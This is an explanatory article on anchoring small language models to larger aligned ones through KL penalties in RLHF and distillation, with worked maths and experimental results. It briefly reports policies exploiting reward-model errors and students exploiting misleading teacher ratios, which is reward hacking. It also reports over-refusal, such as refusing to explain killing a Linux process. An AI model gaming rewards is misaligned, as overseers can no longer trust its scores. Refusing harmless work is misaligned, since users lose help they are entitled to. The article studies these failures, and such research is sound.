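# When anchoring a small language model to a much larger one helps or harms its alignment

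## What does it mean to anchor a small model to a larger one?

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole reply, so a model is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. Researchers call such a rule a policy.

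Developers first train a language model to predict a huge amount of existing text, which leaves it good at continuing documents but poor at answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Given the start of a sentence about the US president in 2006, it names George W. Bush and then continues with text about executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, turns such a model into an assistant that answers the question and stops.

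The simplest kind of fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. In another kind, the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a numerical score called the reward, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a separate model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which one they would prefer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on these choices, without a reward model.

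Anchoring adds a penalty to training that grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from those of a fixed model. The fixed model is normally a copy of the trained model, saved before this stage of training began. Developers can instead use a larger model that they have already aligned, meaning trained to behave as people want, in the hope that a small model (roughly 0.1 to 8 billion parameters in most experiments) will learn its good behaviour. The idea draws on distillation, in which a small model, the student, learns to match the outputs of a larger one, the teacher.

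### KL divergence and its two directions

The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ).

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of how much more probable each outcome is under P than under Q. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It depends on the order of P and Q because the average ignores outcomes that P never produces.

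Suppose a user makes a borderline request, and the reply can open with only one of two tokens, "Sorry" or "Sure". The teacher gives each a probability of 0.5. The student gives "Sorry" 0.99 and "Sure" 0.01. Averaged over the student's outputs, the divergence is 0.99·ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01·ln(0.01/0.5), or about 0.64. Averaged over the teacher's outputs, it is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61. If the teacher instead gives "Sorry" 0.99 and "Sure" 0.01, and the student gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 1.61 over the student's outputs and 0.64 over the teacher's.

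The average over the student's outputs, KL(student ‖ teacher), is the reverse KL. It heavily penalizes a student for often producing outputs the teacher almost never would, but penalizes it fairly lightly for dropping half of the kinds of outputs the teacher produces. The average over the teacher's outputs, KL(teacher ‖ student), is the forward KL, which penalizes dropping the teacher's outputs heavily and producing ones the teacher almost never would fairly lightly. Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mode-covering", where a mode is a cluster of probable outputs.

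If the student were large enough to copy the teacher perfectly, the choice between forward and reverse KL would hardly matter, because both would be zero. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that this equivalence assumes a student with sufficient capacity, which is rare in real distillation. For a small model, the direction of the KL therefore determines which errors remain. Early distillation work used forward KL, but recent work on language models increasingly favours reverse KL.

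### The standard objective

RLHF usually combines the reward and the penalty in one objective, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives in the standard form:

maximise E[ reward(x, y) ] − β · KL( policy ‖ reference )

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's response to it, and E is the average over many prompts and responses. The reference is the fixed model, and the KL coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for departing from it. The divergence is the reverse KL because the policy writes the responses. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a penalty of this kind.

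In practice, the program estimates the penalty token by token, as β times the difference between the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference assign to the token just generated. If β is 0.1 and the policy assigned the token a probability of 0.6, the penalty is about 0.07 when the reference assigned it 0.3, and about 0.53 when the reference assigned it 0.003. The penalty applies at every token, whereas the reward normally arrives once, at the end of the response.

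The reference is usually a copy of the policy from the start of training, used to prevent drift. A reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy trained hard enough against it will exploit its errors. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with both. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. In bad cases, any reader can see the damage. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that can be followed but ends in badly wrong answers.

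The penalty's effect depends heavily on β. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001, and divergences were typically below 100, so the penalty typically lowered the reward by at most about 0.1. On their scale, a gap of 0.1 between two answers means people prefer the higher-scoring one about 52 times in 100. They suspected the penalty might be unnecessary.

In ordinary RLHF, the reference model is a copy of the initial policy, so the divergence between them starts at zero and the penalty only resists later movement. With a larger model as the reference, the divergence is above zero from the start, so the penalty begins moving the policy before the reward has had any effect.

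### Three arrangements

Research papers use similar formulas for three different set-ups, and results from one do not automatically hold for another.

| Arrangement | Fixed model | Separate reward? | Purpose of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-anchoring (ordinary RLHF) | The policy's own starting copy | Yes | Prevent drift |
| Teacher-anchoring with a reward | A larger, aligned model | Yes | Prevent drift and pass on the larger model's behaviour |
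| Distillation | A larger model | No | Pass on the larger model's behaviour |

On-policy distillation and reinforcement learning with a reference model can use almost the same code. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes its method as a one-line change to existing reinforcement-learning programs that replaces the reference model with the teacher and uses the negative reverse KL as the only training signal. "On-policy" means that the student writes the text and the teacher supplies guidance on it. Song and Zheng (2026) define the term the same way in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*. In off-policy distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote.

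Few studies have directly tested teacher-anchoring with a reward, the exact arrangement in question. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, complain that researchers have worked at length on how to regularise a policy while taking the reference model as given. DPO also uses a reference model, and *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that stronger ones helped only when they were compatible with the model being trained.

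The clearest test with a reward is in mathematics. *KDRL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with a reward for correct answers and a reverse-KL penalty toward a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The student began with an average score of 51.4 on six mathematics benchmarks, against the teacher's 72.5. The reward alone raised the student's score to 54.6, the teacher penalty alone to 56.1, and the combination to 56.8, or 57.2 when β shrank during training. The combination scored highest, but the teacher penalty alone produced most of the gain.

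Xu and colleagues also found the balance hard to strike. A β of 0.005 made responses so long that many hit the length limit, while 0.001 made too little use of the teacher's guidance. Part of the difficulty is that the penalty also applies to correct answers, wherever their wording differs from what the teacher would have written.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection in *Reinforcement-aware Knowledge Distillation for LLM Reasoning*. The plain penalty pulls the student toward the teacher even where the teacher's behavior earns less reward, so they weight the teacher's influence by whether it helps the current update. Their method beat the plain penalty on logic and mathematics, with students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and teachers of up to 32 billion. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) applies a reward and a teacher penalty to cross-lingual question answering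 from retrieved English documents.

None of these experiments is about alignment. In mathematics and logic, a program can check the answer, so the reward is mostly accurate. A reward for good behaviour is usually a trained model's estimate, which leaves more errors for the anchor to correct for. The teacher in the mathematics experiment was also less than five times the student's size, a small difference compared with those developers would like to work with.

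### What counts as aligned behaviour

Experimenters have to turn "aligned" into something they can count, and most of them settle on a few behaviours.

AlpacaEval and MT-Bench test how well a model follows instructions. AlpacaEval uses a large language model as a judge and reports a win rate, the share of instructions on which the judge prefers the tested model's answer to a baseline model's. MT-Bench has a judge rate answers in short conversations on a scale of 1 to 10. Both cost less than human raters, but both can be gamed. The judges favoured long answers, so AlpacaEval's maintainers added a correction for length. Lambert points to a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 that outscored far larger ones on AlpacaEval, and says that small models tuned in this way do not match them in real use. A higher win rate for a small model is therefore weak evidence that it has become a better assistant.

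**Refusing harmful requests.** The usual figure is the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests with which the model complies. Lower is safer.

**Answering harmless requests.** A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without a count of the harmless requests the model refuses. In a well-known early case, a user asked how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program), and the model declined, saying it could not help harm Linux processes or any other living being. *SafeSteer* (2026), a study of safety training by distillation, counts refusals on AlpacaEval's 805 harmless instructions by searching for stock refusal phrases, and adds a model as judge where phrase-matching might miscount. The study's teacher model, which its developers had steered toward safety, refused nearly all 805.

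**Honesty about uncertainty** is the hardest to measure. Many papers use TruthfulQA, a set of questions for which popular misconceptions suggest false answers, but it tests whether a model avoids falsehoods more than whether it admits ignorance. The reward can also discourage this honesty. Bai and colleagues found three comparisons in an evaluation set on which their largest reward model was confidently wrong, and in all three it scored a polished, misleading answer above an admission of not knowing.

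### Why anyone would try it

Small models are cheap to run, easy to update and can improve privacy by running on a user's own hardware, but aligning them has been difficult. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, uses the phrase "alignment tax" for the ability that a model loses when developers align it. An earlier paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), had already reported that the tax varied with model size. A prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour made small models noticeably worse at programming tests, while models of 13 and 52 billion parameters improved.

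Bai and colleagues then measured the effect of RLHF itself on seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They averaged accuracy over standard tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. When the prompts contained no worked examples, RLHF lowered the scores of the small models and raised those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. The same was true of programming. The small reward models were also worse at balancing competing aims. When they raised the weight on harmlessness tenfold, the smallest reward model lost 7.4% of its accuracy in judging helpfulness, while the largest lost 1.5%.

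This result is from 2022, and the paper notes a confounder. Almost all the human feedback concerned text written by 52-billion-parameter models, so the small policies were learning from judgements about answers unlike their own. Small models have also improved a great deal since then, so 13 billion parameters should not be treated as a fixed threshold. However, *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) still found that a 500-million-parameter model gained nothing from DPO.

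Gao and colleagues propose using a larger model that has already learned the preferences well as a teacher. They argue partly that a teacher provides more information than a reward model does. A reward model gives one number for a whole response, so the small model needs many such numbers to learn which words lowered the score. A teacher gives a probability for every possible token at every position.

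## What does the KL penalty push the small model towards?

If a policy could take any shape at all, one formula would give the best compromise between the reward and the KL penalty:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference assigns to reply y, r(x, y) is the reply's reward, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. The formula multiplies the reference's probability for each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales.

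*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimal policy. For a fixed prompt, moving a little probability onto reply y changes the reward term in proportion to r(y) and the penalty term in proportion to β·(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1). At the optimum, shifting probability from one reply to another cannot improve the objective, so r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be the same for every reply. Solving for π(y) gives π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

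The formula is easiest to read as a comparison between two replies, a and b, because Z(x) then cancels:

π*(a) / π*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that two replies with the same reward keep the relative probability they have under the reference, whatever the value of β. A small model anchored to a larger one should therefore inherit the larger model's preferences between replies that earn the same reward. The formula also multiplies by the reference's probability, so a reply with zero probability under the reference stays at zero however high its reward. This matters if the reference has lost a behaviour, for instance because someone shrank that model.

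Where the reward does distinguish between replies, a well-behaved reference protects against a bad reward only if β is large compared with the reward's errors. Suppose the larger model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.99, and a faulty reward model scores compliance one point higher than refusal. With β at 1, the best policy still refuses 97% of the time. With β at 0.1, it refuses less than 0.5% of the time. Refusal and compliance are equally likely at a β of about 0.22. At the 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, a reward error of less than 0.005 would be enough to cancel a 99-to-1 preference for refusing.

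A small β can cause problems even when the reward is good. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) blended a 7-billion-parameter model's probabilities with those of its unaligned version to imitate the effect of changing β without retraining. Asked how to make a fake credit card, the unaligned version gave instructions, and the aligned model advised strongly against it. With a blend equivalent to a β ten times smaller, the reply still warned against the crime but began to lose coherence.

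### Distillation as a special case

If the reward is zero, the exponential factor is 1 and the best policy is the reference, which is the larger model π_T. Training then reduces to on-policy distillation, which minimises KL(π ‖ π_T), and β no longer balances reward against the KL penalty.

The connection also runs the other way. Let π_0 be the small model's own starting copy. Adding and subtracting log π_0 inside the divergence gives

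KL(π ‖ π_T) = KL(π ‖ π_0) − E[ log( π_T / π_0 ) ]

where E is the average over the small model's own replies. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, use this identity to show that on-policy distillation is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty toward the model's own copy, a β of exactly 1, and log(π_T/π_0) as the reward. A reply earns a positive reward if the larger model gives it more probability than the small model originally did. Putting that reward into the closed-form optimum returns π_T, as it should.

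The same substitution works when there is also a separate reward r:

E[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_T) = E[ r + β·log( π_T / π_0 ) ] − β·KL(π ‖ π_0)

So replacing the usual reference with a larger model is equivalent to keeping the usual reference and adding a second reward. This second reward covers every difference between the two reference models, including vocabulary, length, factual knowledge and style, and the larger model's good behaviour may account for only a small part of it.

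Yang and colleagues propose making it more specific by replacing π_0 in the ratio with the teacher as it was before its own reinforcement learning, so that the reward reflects only what that training changed. This has no effect at β = 1, where the extra model cancels out, so they tested it with the log-ratio weighted 1.25 times as heavily as the penalty. The replacement improved a 1.7-billion-parameter student of a 4-billion-parameter teacher in mathematics and programming. Developers need the earlier version of the teacher to do this, and many companies do not release it.

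Extra weight on the log-ratio pushes the student past the teacher, in the direction from π_0 to π_T. With a student and teacher of the same size, a weight of 1.25 raised the average on four mathematics benchmarks to 48.0, compared with 46.5 for ordinary distillation and 46.0 for the teacher. A weight of 1.5 could destabilise training and lower scores, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the student had begun to exploit tokens with misleadingly large ratios. Thinking Machines calls the reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher considers the student's behaviour probable. That seems right for plain distillation, but the guarantee no longer holds once a developer changes the weights or adds a reward.

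*On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) already used this combined objective, written as (1 − α) times the reward minus α times the divergence from a teacher. This is equivalent to a β of α/(1 − α). The reward came from AI feedback and was meant to reduce made-up content in summaries, while the teacher was meant to improve the student's other abilities.

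### When the student cannot reach the reference

The argument so far assumed that the policy could represent any distribution, but a small model can't. A larger reference differs most from the usual one in how this limit affects the policy.

A KL penalty towards a copy of the initial small model only resists change, whereas a penalty towards a larger model pulls the small model towards that larger model from the start. This pull fades if the small model can reproduce the larger one. Otherwise, some penalty remains at the end of training, and training has to balance the reward against it throughout.

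A student can match some teachers but falls short of others. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, then used it to teach the original model. The reverse KL fell to nearly zero, and the student matched the teacher's mathematics score in under 10 updates. This teacher was certainly within reach, since the student had the same architecture and starting point. Yang and colleagues distilled a 30-billion-parameter teacher that averaged 59.7 on their mathematics benchmarks. Their 4-billion-parameter student rose from 15.4 to 42.6, and their 1.7-billion-parameter student from 8.8 to 23.1. The smaller student finished much further below the teacher, although benchmark scores don't measure divergence and longer training might have narrowed the gap.

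What does training aim for if the target is out of reach? Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the answer in one line. For any policy π, the value of the objective is

β · [ log Z − KL(π ‖ π*) ]

Since log Z does not depend on the policy, the best a limited model can do is get as close as possible to π* in reverse KL. More data does not remove the remaining distance. In *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) prove two-part bounds on a student's final divergence from its teacher. One part shrinks as the number of training texts grows. The other is a multiple of the best available student's divergence from the teacher, and it is zero only if some available student equals the teacher.

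They also show that common training methods can miss the best student. These methods judge a candidate policy on text that earlier versions of the student wrote. In their constructed example, a bad policy often reaches a situation that a good policy would handle badly but almost never reach. The good policy therefore looks worse on the bad policy's text, so training can stay with the bad one indefinitely.

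Lowering β gives the reward more weight, but a limited model can then lose most of the reference's variety. Dymetman compares policies in a toy problem with five possible outputs, three of them correct. The ideal policy gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the reference. One imperfect policy is correct 93% of the time and nearly matches those proportions. Another is correct 98% of the time but puts almost all its probability on a single answer. If the model can't reach the ideal policy, the second imperfect policy scores better on the objective than the first once β is small enough.

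### An illustration with refusals

This example uses invented numbers to show what "as close as possible" means for a safety behaviour. A teacher refuses harmful prompts with probability 0.99 and harmless ones with probability 0.02. The student is too weak to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, so it has to refuse both at the same rate.

Under forward KL, the best single refusal rate is the average of the teacher's rates, which is 0.505 with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Under reverse KL, the best single rate comes from averaging the teacher's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). These are about 4.60 for the harmful prompts and −3.89 for the harmless ones, and their average of 0.35 corresponds to a refusal rate of 0.587.

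| Student's ability to tell prompts apart | Share of harmful prompts | Forward KL: refuses harmful / harmless | Reverse KL: refuses harmful / harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50.5% / 50.5% | 58.7% / 58.7% |
| None | 10% | 11.7% / 11.7% | 4.6% / 4.6% |
| Sorts 90% of each kind correctly | 50% | 81.5% / 19.5% | 88.4% / 13.9% |
| Perfect | Any | 99% / 2% | 99% / 2% |

Changing the direction of the KL moves the results by a few percentage points, while making the student fairly good at recognizing harmful prompts moves them by 30 or more. A student that perfectly distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones matches the teacher under either direction. In this example, the student is limited by how well it can tell the prompts apart, and no choice of divergence makes up for that.

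The second row is closer to real use, where most prompts are harmless. Reverse KL cuts the student's refusal rate on harmful prompts to 4.6%. Forward KL gives 11.7%, which equals the teacher's overall refusal rate on this mixture. A developer who compared only the overall rates would conclude that the behaviour had transferred perfectly, even though the student complies with 88% of harmful prompts.

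An accurate reward would not help this student either. Suppose the student earns 1 point for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one. If half the prompts are harmful, every refusal rate earns the same average reward, so the reward has no effect. If 90% are harmless, refusing less often earns more. Combined with a reverse-KL penalty at a β of 1, the reward would then lower the refusal rate from 4.6% to about 2.1%.

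Reverse KL can also drop a behaviour that is rare among the teacher's replies to a single prompt. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves in general that when a teacher mixes several clearly separate kinds of output and the student can produce only one, the reverse KL is −log w, where w is the probability that the teacher produces that kind. The reverse KL is therefore lowest when the student produces the teacher's most common kind. Suppose a teacher answers a medical question directly 90% of the time and otherwise says that it is unsure. The penalty for a student that always answers directly is only 0.105 under reverse KL, but would be infinite under forward KL.

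### Does forward KL cover and reverse KL seek?

Papers often summarize this by calling forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) credits this rule to a 2005 report by Minka, and textbooks usually illustrate it with a single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two humps. *Choosy Babies Need One Coach* (2024) traces the use of reverse KL in language-model distillation to two methods, MiniLLM, by Gu and colleagues, and Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD), by Agarwal and colleagues.

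The motive in both cases was the student's limited capacity. A small model trained to cover everything a large one might write can give probability to text that the large one would almost never write, which Agarwal and colleagues warn can cause hallucination. When they switched from forward to reverse KL in a summarisation task, the students' summaries became less varied and often better. The quality gap narrowed when they sampled more conservatively, and the best divergence varied from task to task.

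Zucchet and Linderman (2026) test the rule most carefully, in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*. They measure entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one next token and grows as it spreads that probability more evenly. They first prove that the direction of the KL divergence hardly matters when the student is already close to the teacher, because both divergences then push the student nearly the same way, so the rule can only apply where the two models differ substantially.

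Under forward KL, a student that cannot match its teacher ends up less certain than the teacher on average, because its average entropy at the end of training equals the teacher's plus whatever forward KL remains. In the refusal example, with equal numbers of each kind of prompt, the teacher's average entropy is 0.077 and the remaining divergence is 0.616, so the student's entropy is 0.693, the maximum for a choice between two options.

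Reverse KL is less predictable. In Zucchet and Linderman's toy model, it made the student more certain than the teacher until the task became too hard for the student, at which point the student's entropy jumped above the teacher's. The refusal example is also past this point. The student's entropy under reverse KL is 0.678, far above the teacher's 0.077, and its answer is a compromise, although the rule predicts that it would pick one side.

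This reversal may be uncommon in practice. Zucchet and Linderman distilled three larger Qwen3 models into a 600-million-parameter student on mathematics problems. Reverse KL lowered the student's entropy with all three teachers and forward KL raised it, whether the student or the teacher generated the training text. The direction of the KL mattered two to three times as much as the source of the text. They never saw reverse KL raise a language model's average entropy, though they expect it to do so in some contexts. Those contexts seem likely to include prompts that a small model cannot classify as harmful or harmless.

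None of this makes one direction better in general. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compares the two for a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher and a 546-million-parameter student, and recommends forward KL. Forward KL gave a lower, and so better, cross-entropy on real text than reverse KL (2.42 versus 2.70). However, cross-entropy penalizes a model for giving low probability to real text, and forward KL trains the student to avoid nearly the same thing, so this result is weak evidence about the quality of what the student writes.

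Lambert argues that reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's earlier abilities than imitating example answers does, although the rule suggests the opposite. Reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL, so a model that already has several modes can move one of them onto the new target and leave the rest alone. Imitation minimises forward KL, which draws probability away from the old modes to cover the new ones.

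Adding a reward weakens the rule further. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the reward, the reference and β together determine how concentrated the best policy is, and that a small β usually concentrates it on one kind of high-reward reply. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the best policy under a forward-KL penalty and finds that it also concentrates once the gap in reward is large relative to β, though much more gently. For example, if the reference gives two replies equal probability, their rewards differ by one point and β is 0.1, the worse reply keeps at most 5% of the probability under a forward-KL penalty, by that paper's bound, compared with about 0.005% under a reverse-KL penalty.

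This affects what to monitor when training a small model. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both forward and reverse KL during reinforcement learning with the usual reference. Raising β quickly reduced the reverse KL, which training penalized, but the forward KL fell much more slowly. The paper interprets this gap as a sign that the policy had dropped some of the reference's ways of solving problems. Reverse KL can therefore be low even when the small model has stopped producing some of the reference's behaviours.

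## Do stronger teachers make worse students?

Researchers have often found that when a student cannot match its teacher, a stronger teacher helps only up to a point, beyond which it produces a worse student. They call this the capacity gap. The evidence comes mostly from distillation without a separate reward, where the student learns from the teacher's probabilities on a fixed dataset or from text that the teacher wrote. The experiments measure prediction, knowledge and reasoning, but not refusals or honesty.

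### Early work on image models

Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, found that a fully trained image classifier was not always the best teacher, and that stopping the teacher's training early reduced the problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, distilled a large teacher into a medium-sized network, the teacher assistant, and then distilled the assistant into the student.

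Stopping the teacher's training early is the more informative remedy because it leaves the teacher's size unchanged. If a partly trained teacher works better than the same network fully trained, the number of parameters cannot be the only problem.

One explanation is that well-trained classifiers become overconfident. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Forward Path Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, set it out by splitting the forward KL into two parts:

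KL(teacher ‖ student) = KL(right class against all others) + (1 − p) · KL(among the wrong classes)

Here p is the teacher's probability for the right class. For a photograph of a cat, the second part carries the information that a cat looks more like a lynx than a lorry. Its weight is 0.2 when p is 0.8 and 0.01 when p is 0.99, so a more confident teacher passes on less of this information.

Assistants have a drawback too. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering and Preserving Category Correlation Knowledge via Adaptive Reciprocal Knowledge Distillation* that each extra step can pass on the teacher's errors again, so the errors can accumulate.

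### A rule for the best teacher size

*Lifting the Curse of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) described the same pattern in language models as "large teacher, poor student". Later that year, Zhang, Li and colleagues proposed a rule in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* that the best teacher is about 2.5 times the size of the student.

They started with ten models from two families, ranging from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They pruned each model to several smaller sizes by removing the parts that contributed least, then used the original to teach each pruned copy on up to 3.9 billion tokens of web text. As the teacher grew, the performance of a student of a given size rose, levelled off and then fell. The best teacher size increased almost exactly linearly with student size, with a slope of 2.498 (R² = 0.9957, where 1 is a perfect fit).

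They then trained 3-billion-parameter students from much larger teachers, using about 126 billion tokens for each student. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Teacher | Teacher's MMLU | Student's MMLU | Teacher's GSM8K | Student's GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 46.0 | 28.5 | 14.1 | 8.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.3 | 26.8 | 24.1 | 5.3 |
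| Llama 2 70B | 68.6 | 26.9 | 53.4 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.8 | 31.7 | 48.8 | 10.4 |

Within the Llama 2 family, the smallest teacher produced the best student. But the newer 8-billion-parameter model, which is nearly as strong as the old 70-billion-parameter one, produced the best student of the four. So a teacher's strength alone can't explain why the larger Llama 2 teachers produced worse students.

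That seems to leave size, but size is seriously confounded with how much of each teacher was cut away. Each student was made by cutting its own teacher down to 3 billion parameters, which removes a little under 60% of a 7-billion-parameter model and about 96% of a 70-billion-parameter one. The students of the largest teachers therefore started out the most damaged, and the rule may partly describe how much of a model one can remove before distillation fails to repair it. Anchoring an existing small model to a larger one involves no such cutting.

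Zhang and colleagues also tried a 5-billion-parameter teacher assistant between the 7-billion-parameter teacher and the student. With the assistant, the student did slightly worse on all six benchmarks. They concede that an assistant might still help with the 70-billion-parameter teacher, where the difference in size is much larger.

### Size or learning ability?

*Distillation Scaling Laws* avoids the pruning problem. Its researchers, mostly at Apple, trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They varied the teacher's size separately from the amount of text it was trained on. The students learned from the teacher's full probabilities on ordinary web text.

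The capacity gap appeared again, but teachers of different sizes produced equally good students if they had the same cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts real text. A small teacher trained for a long time could therefore replace a larger one trained briefly.

The fitted law for the student's cross-entropy L_S is

L_S = L_T + g(L_T, L̃_S) · (A/N^a + B/D^b)^c

where L_T is the teacher's cross-entropy, N is the student's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in its distillation. L̃_S is the cross-entropy that the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of text, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. The factor g grows as the teacher improves:

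g = L_T^(−c₀) · (1 + (L_T / (d₁·L̃_S))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

A better teacher lowers the first term, L_T, but raises the second, which represents the student's difficulty in imitating it. As long as the first effect is larger, better teachers produce better students. But the second effect eventually becomes larger as L_T falls relative to L̃_S, and further improving the teacher then makes the student worse. The law fits the measured results to within about 1%.

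So a teacher's effect depends on how good it is compared with what the student could have learned by itself. Because L̃_S depends on training tokens as well as parameters, the same small model may be able to use a better teacher if it trains for longer. The paper treats the 2.5 rule as a special case. If developers always train teachers with the most efficient balance of size and data, size determines cross-entropy, and a rule about one can be restated as a rule about the other. Developers now often train models on far more text than that balance calls for, and for those models size alone no longer determines cross-entropy.

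The law can also be used to compare distillation with ordinary training, which has no teacher. Given enough text, ordinary training always did at least as well as distillation, and distillation matched it only when the teacher was the best one for that student.

Zhang and colleagues note that most recent small models had teachers close to their proposed size ratio. That may be mainly because large teachers take a lot of computing to run. When the computing budget has to cover both training the teacher and running it, the best teacher under the scaling law is only slightly larger than the student.

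These results are the most careful in the field, but they measure cross-entropy on web text, which is weak evidence about alignment. Two teachers that predict web text equally well can behave very differently when someone asks for help with a crime.

### Long reasoning and small students

Many developers now distil by fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's written reasoning, called a chain of thought. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested ten student models this way, using problems from a set of 7,500 competition mathematics problems. One comparison was between two 32-billion-parameter teachers, one with long reasoning and one with short. The other was between a 72-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter one. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks for students from the Qwen2.5 family.

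| Student | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The smaller students learned more from short reasoning, and the larger ones from long reasoning. The Llama students showed the same reversal between 3 and 8 billion parameters. After training on long reasoning, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student wrote about 3,400 tokens per answer, compared with about 580 after training on short reasoning, and in one example it repeated itself and never stopped.

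The evidence about teacher size is weaker. Only students with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer did worse with the larger teacher, and the difference was 0.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter student. Two of the five benchmarks have only 30 and 40 questions, so one answer on either can change the average by half a point or more.

The long-reasoning result has lasted better in the literature. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (November 2026) still summarises earlier work as finding that small students learn better from short solutions and get much worse when trained on even a small amount of long-reasoning data.

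### The 2026 re-examination

In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (April 2026), Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase reran the Qwen experiments with the original data and training settings. They also included the students' scores before distillation, which the original comparison lacked, and found that distillation had made the student worse in most cases. The original study had therefore mostly compared how much different teachers harmed their students, and doing less harm does not make a teacher better in a way that matters to developers.

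They objected to two other features of the design. Some students were larger than their teachers, which defeats the usual purpose of distillation. The training data also included only problems that both teachers had solved. This is a sensible way to isolate the quality of the explanations, but it excludes the harder problems that only the stronger teacher can solve.

The missing baseline also made a proposed remedy look better than it was. Li and colleagues reported better students when they mixed long with short reasoning, or large-teacher with small-teacher solutions, but their mixed runs made one-tenth as many parameter updates as the runs used for comparison. When Kajitsuka and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter student the same number of updates in both conditions, the large teacher's solutions alone did at least as well as the mixture.

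For a fairer test, they needed tasks on which distillation helps. From the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, they chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 percentage points on average. The students had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each teacher could use every training problem it solved.

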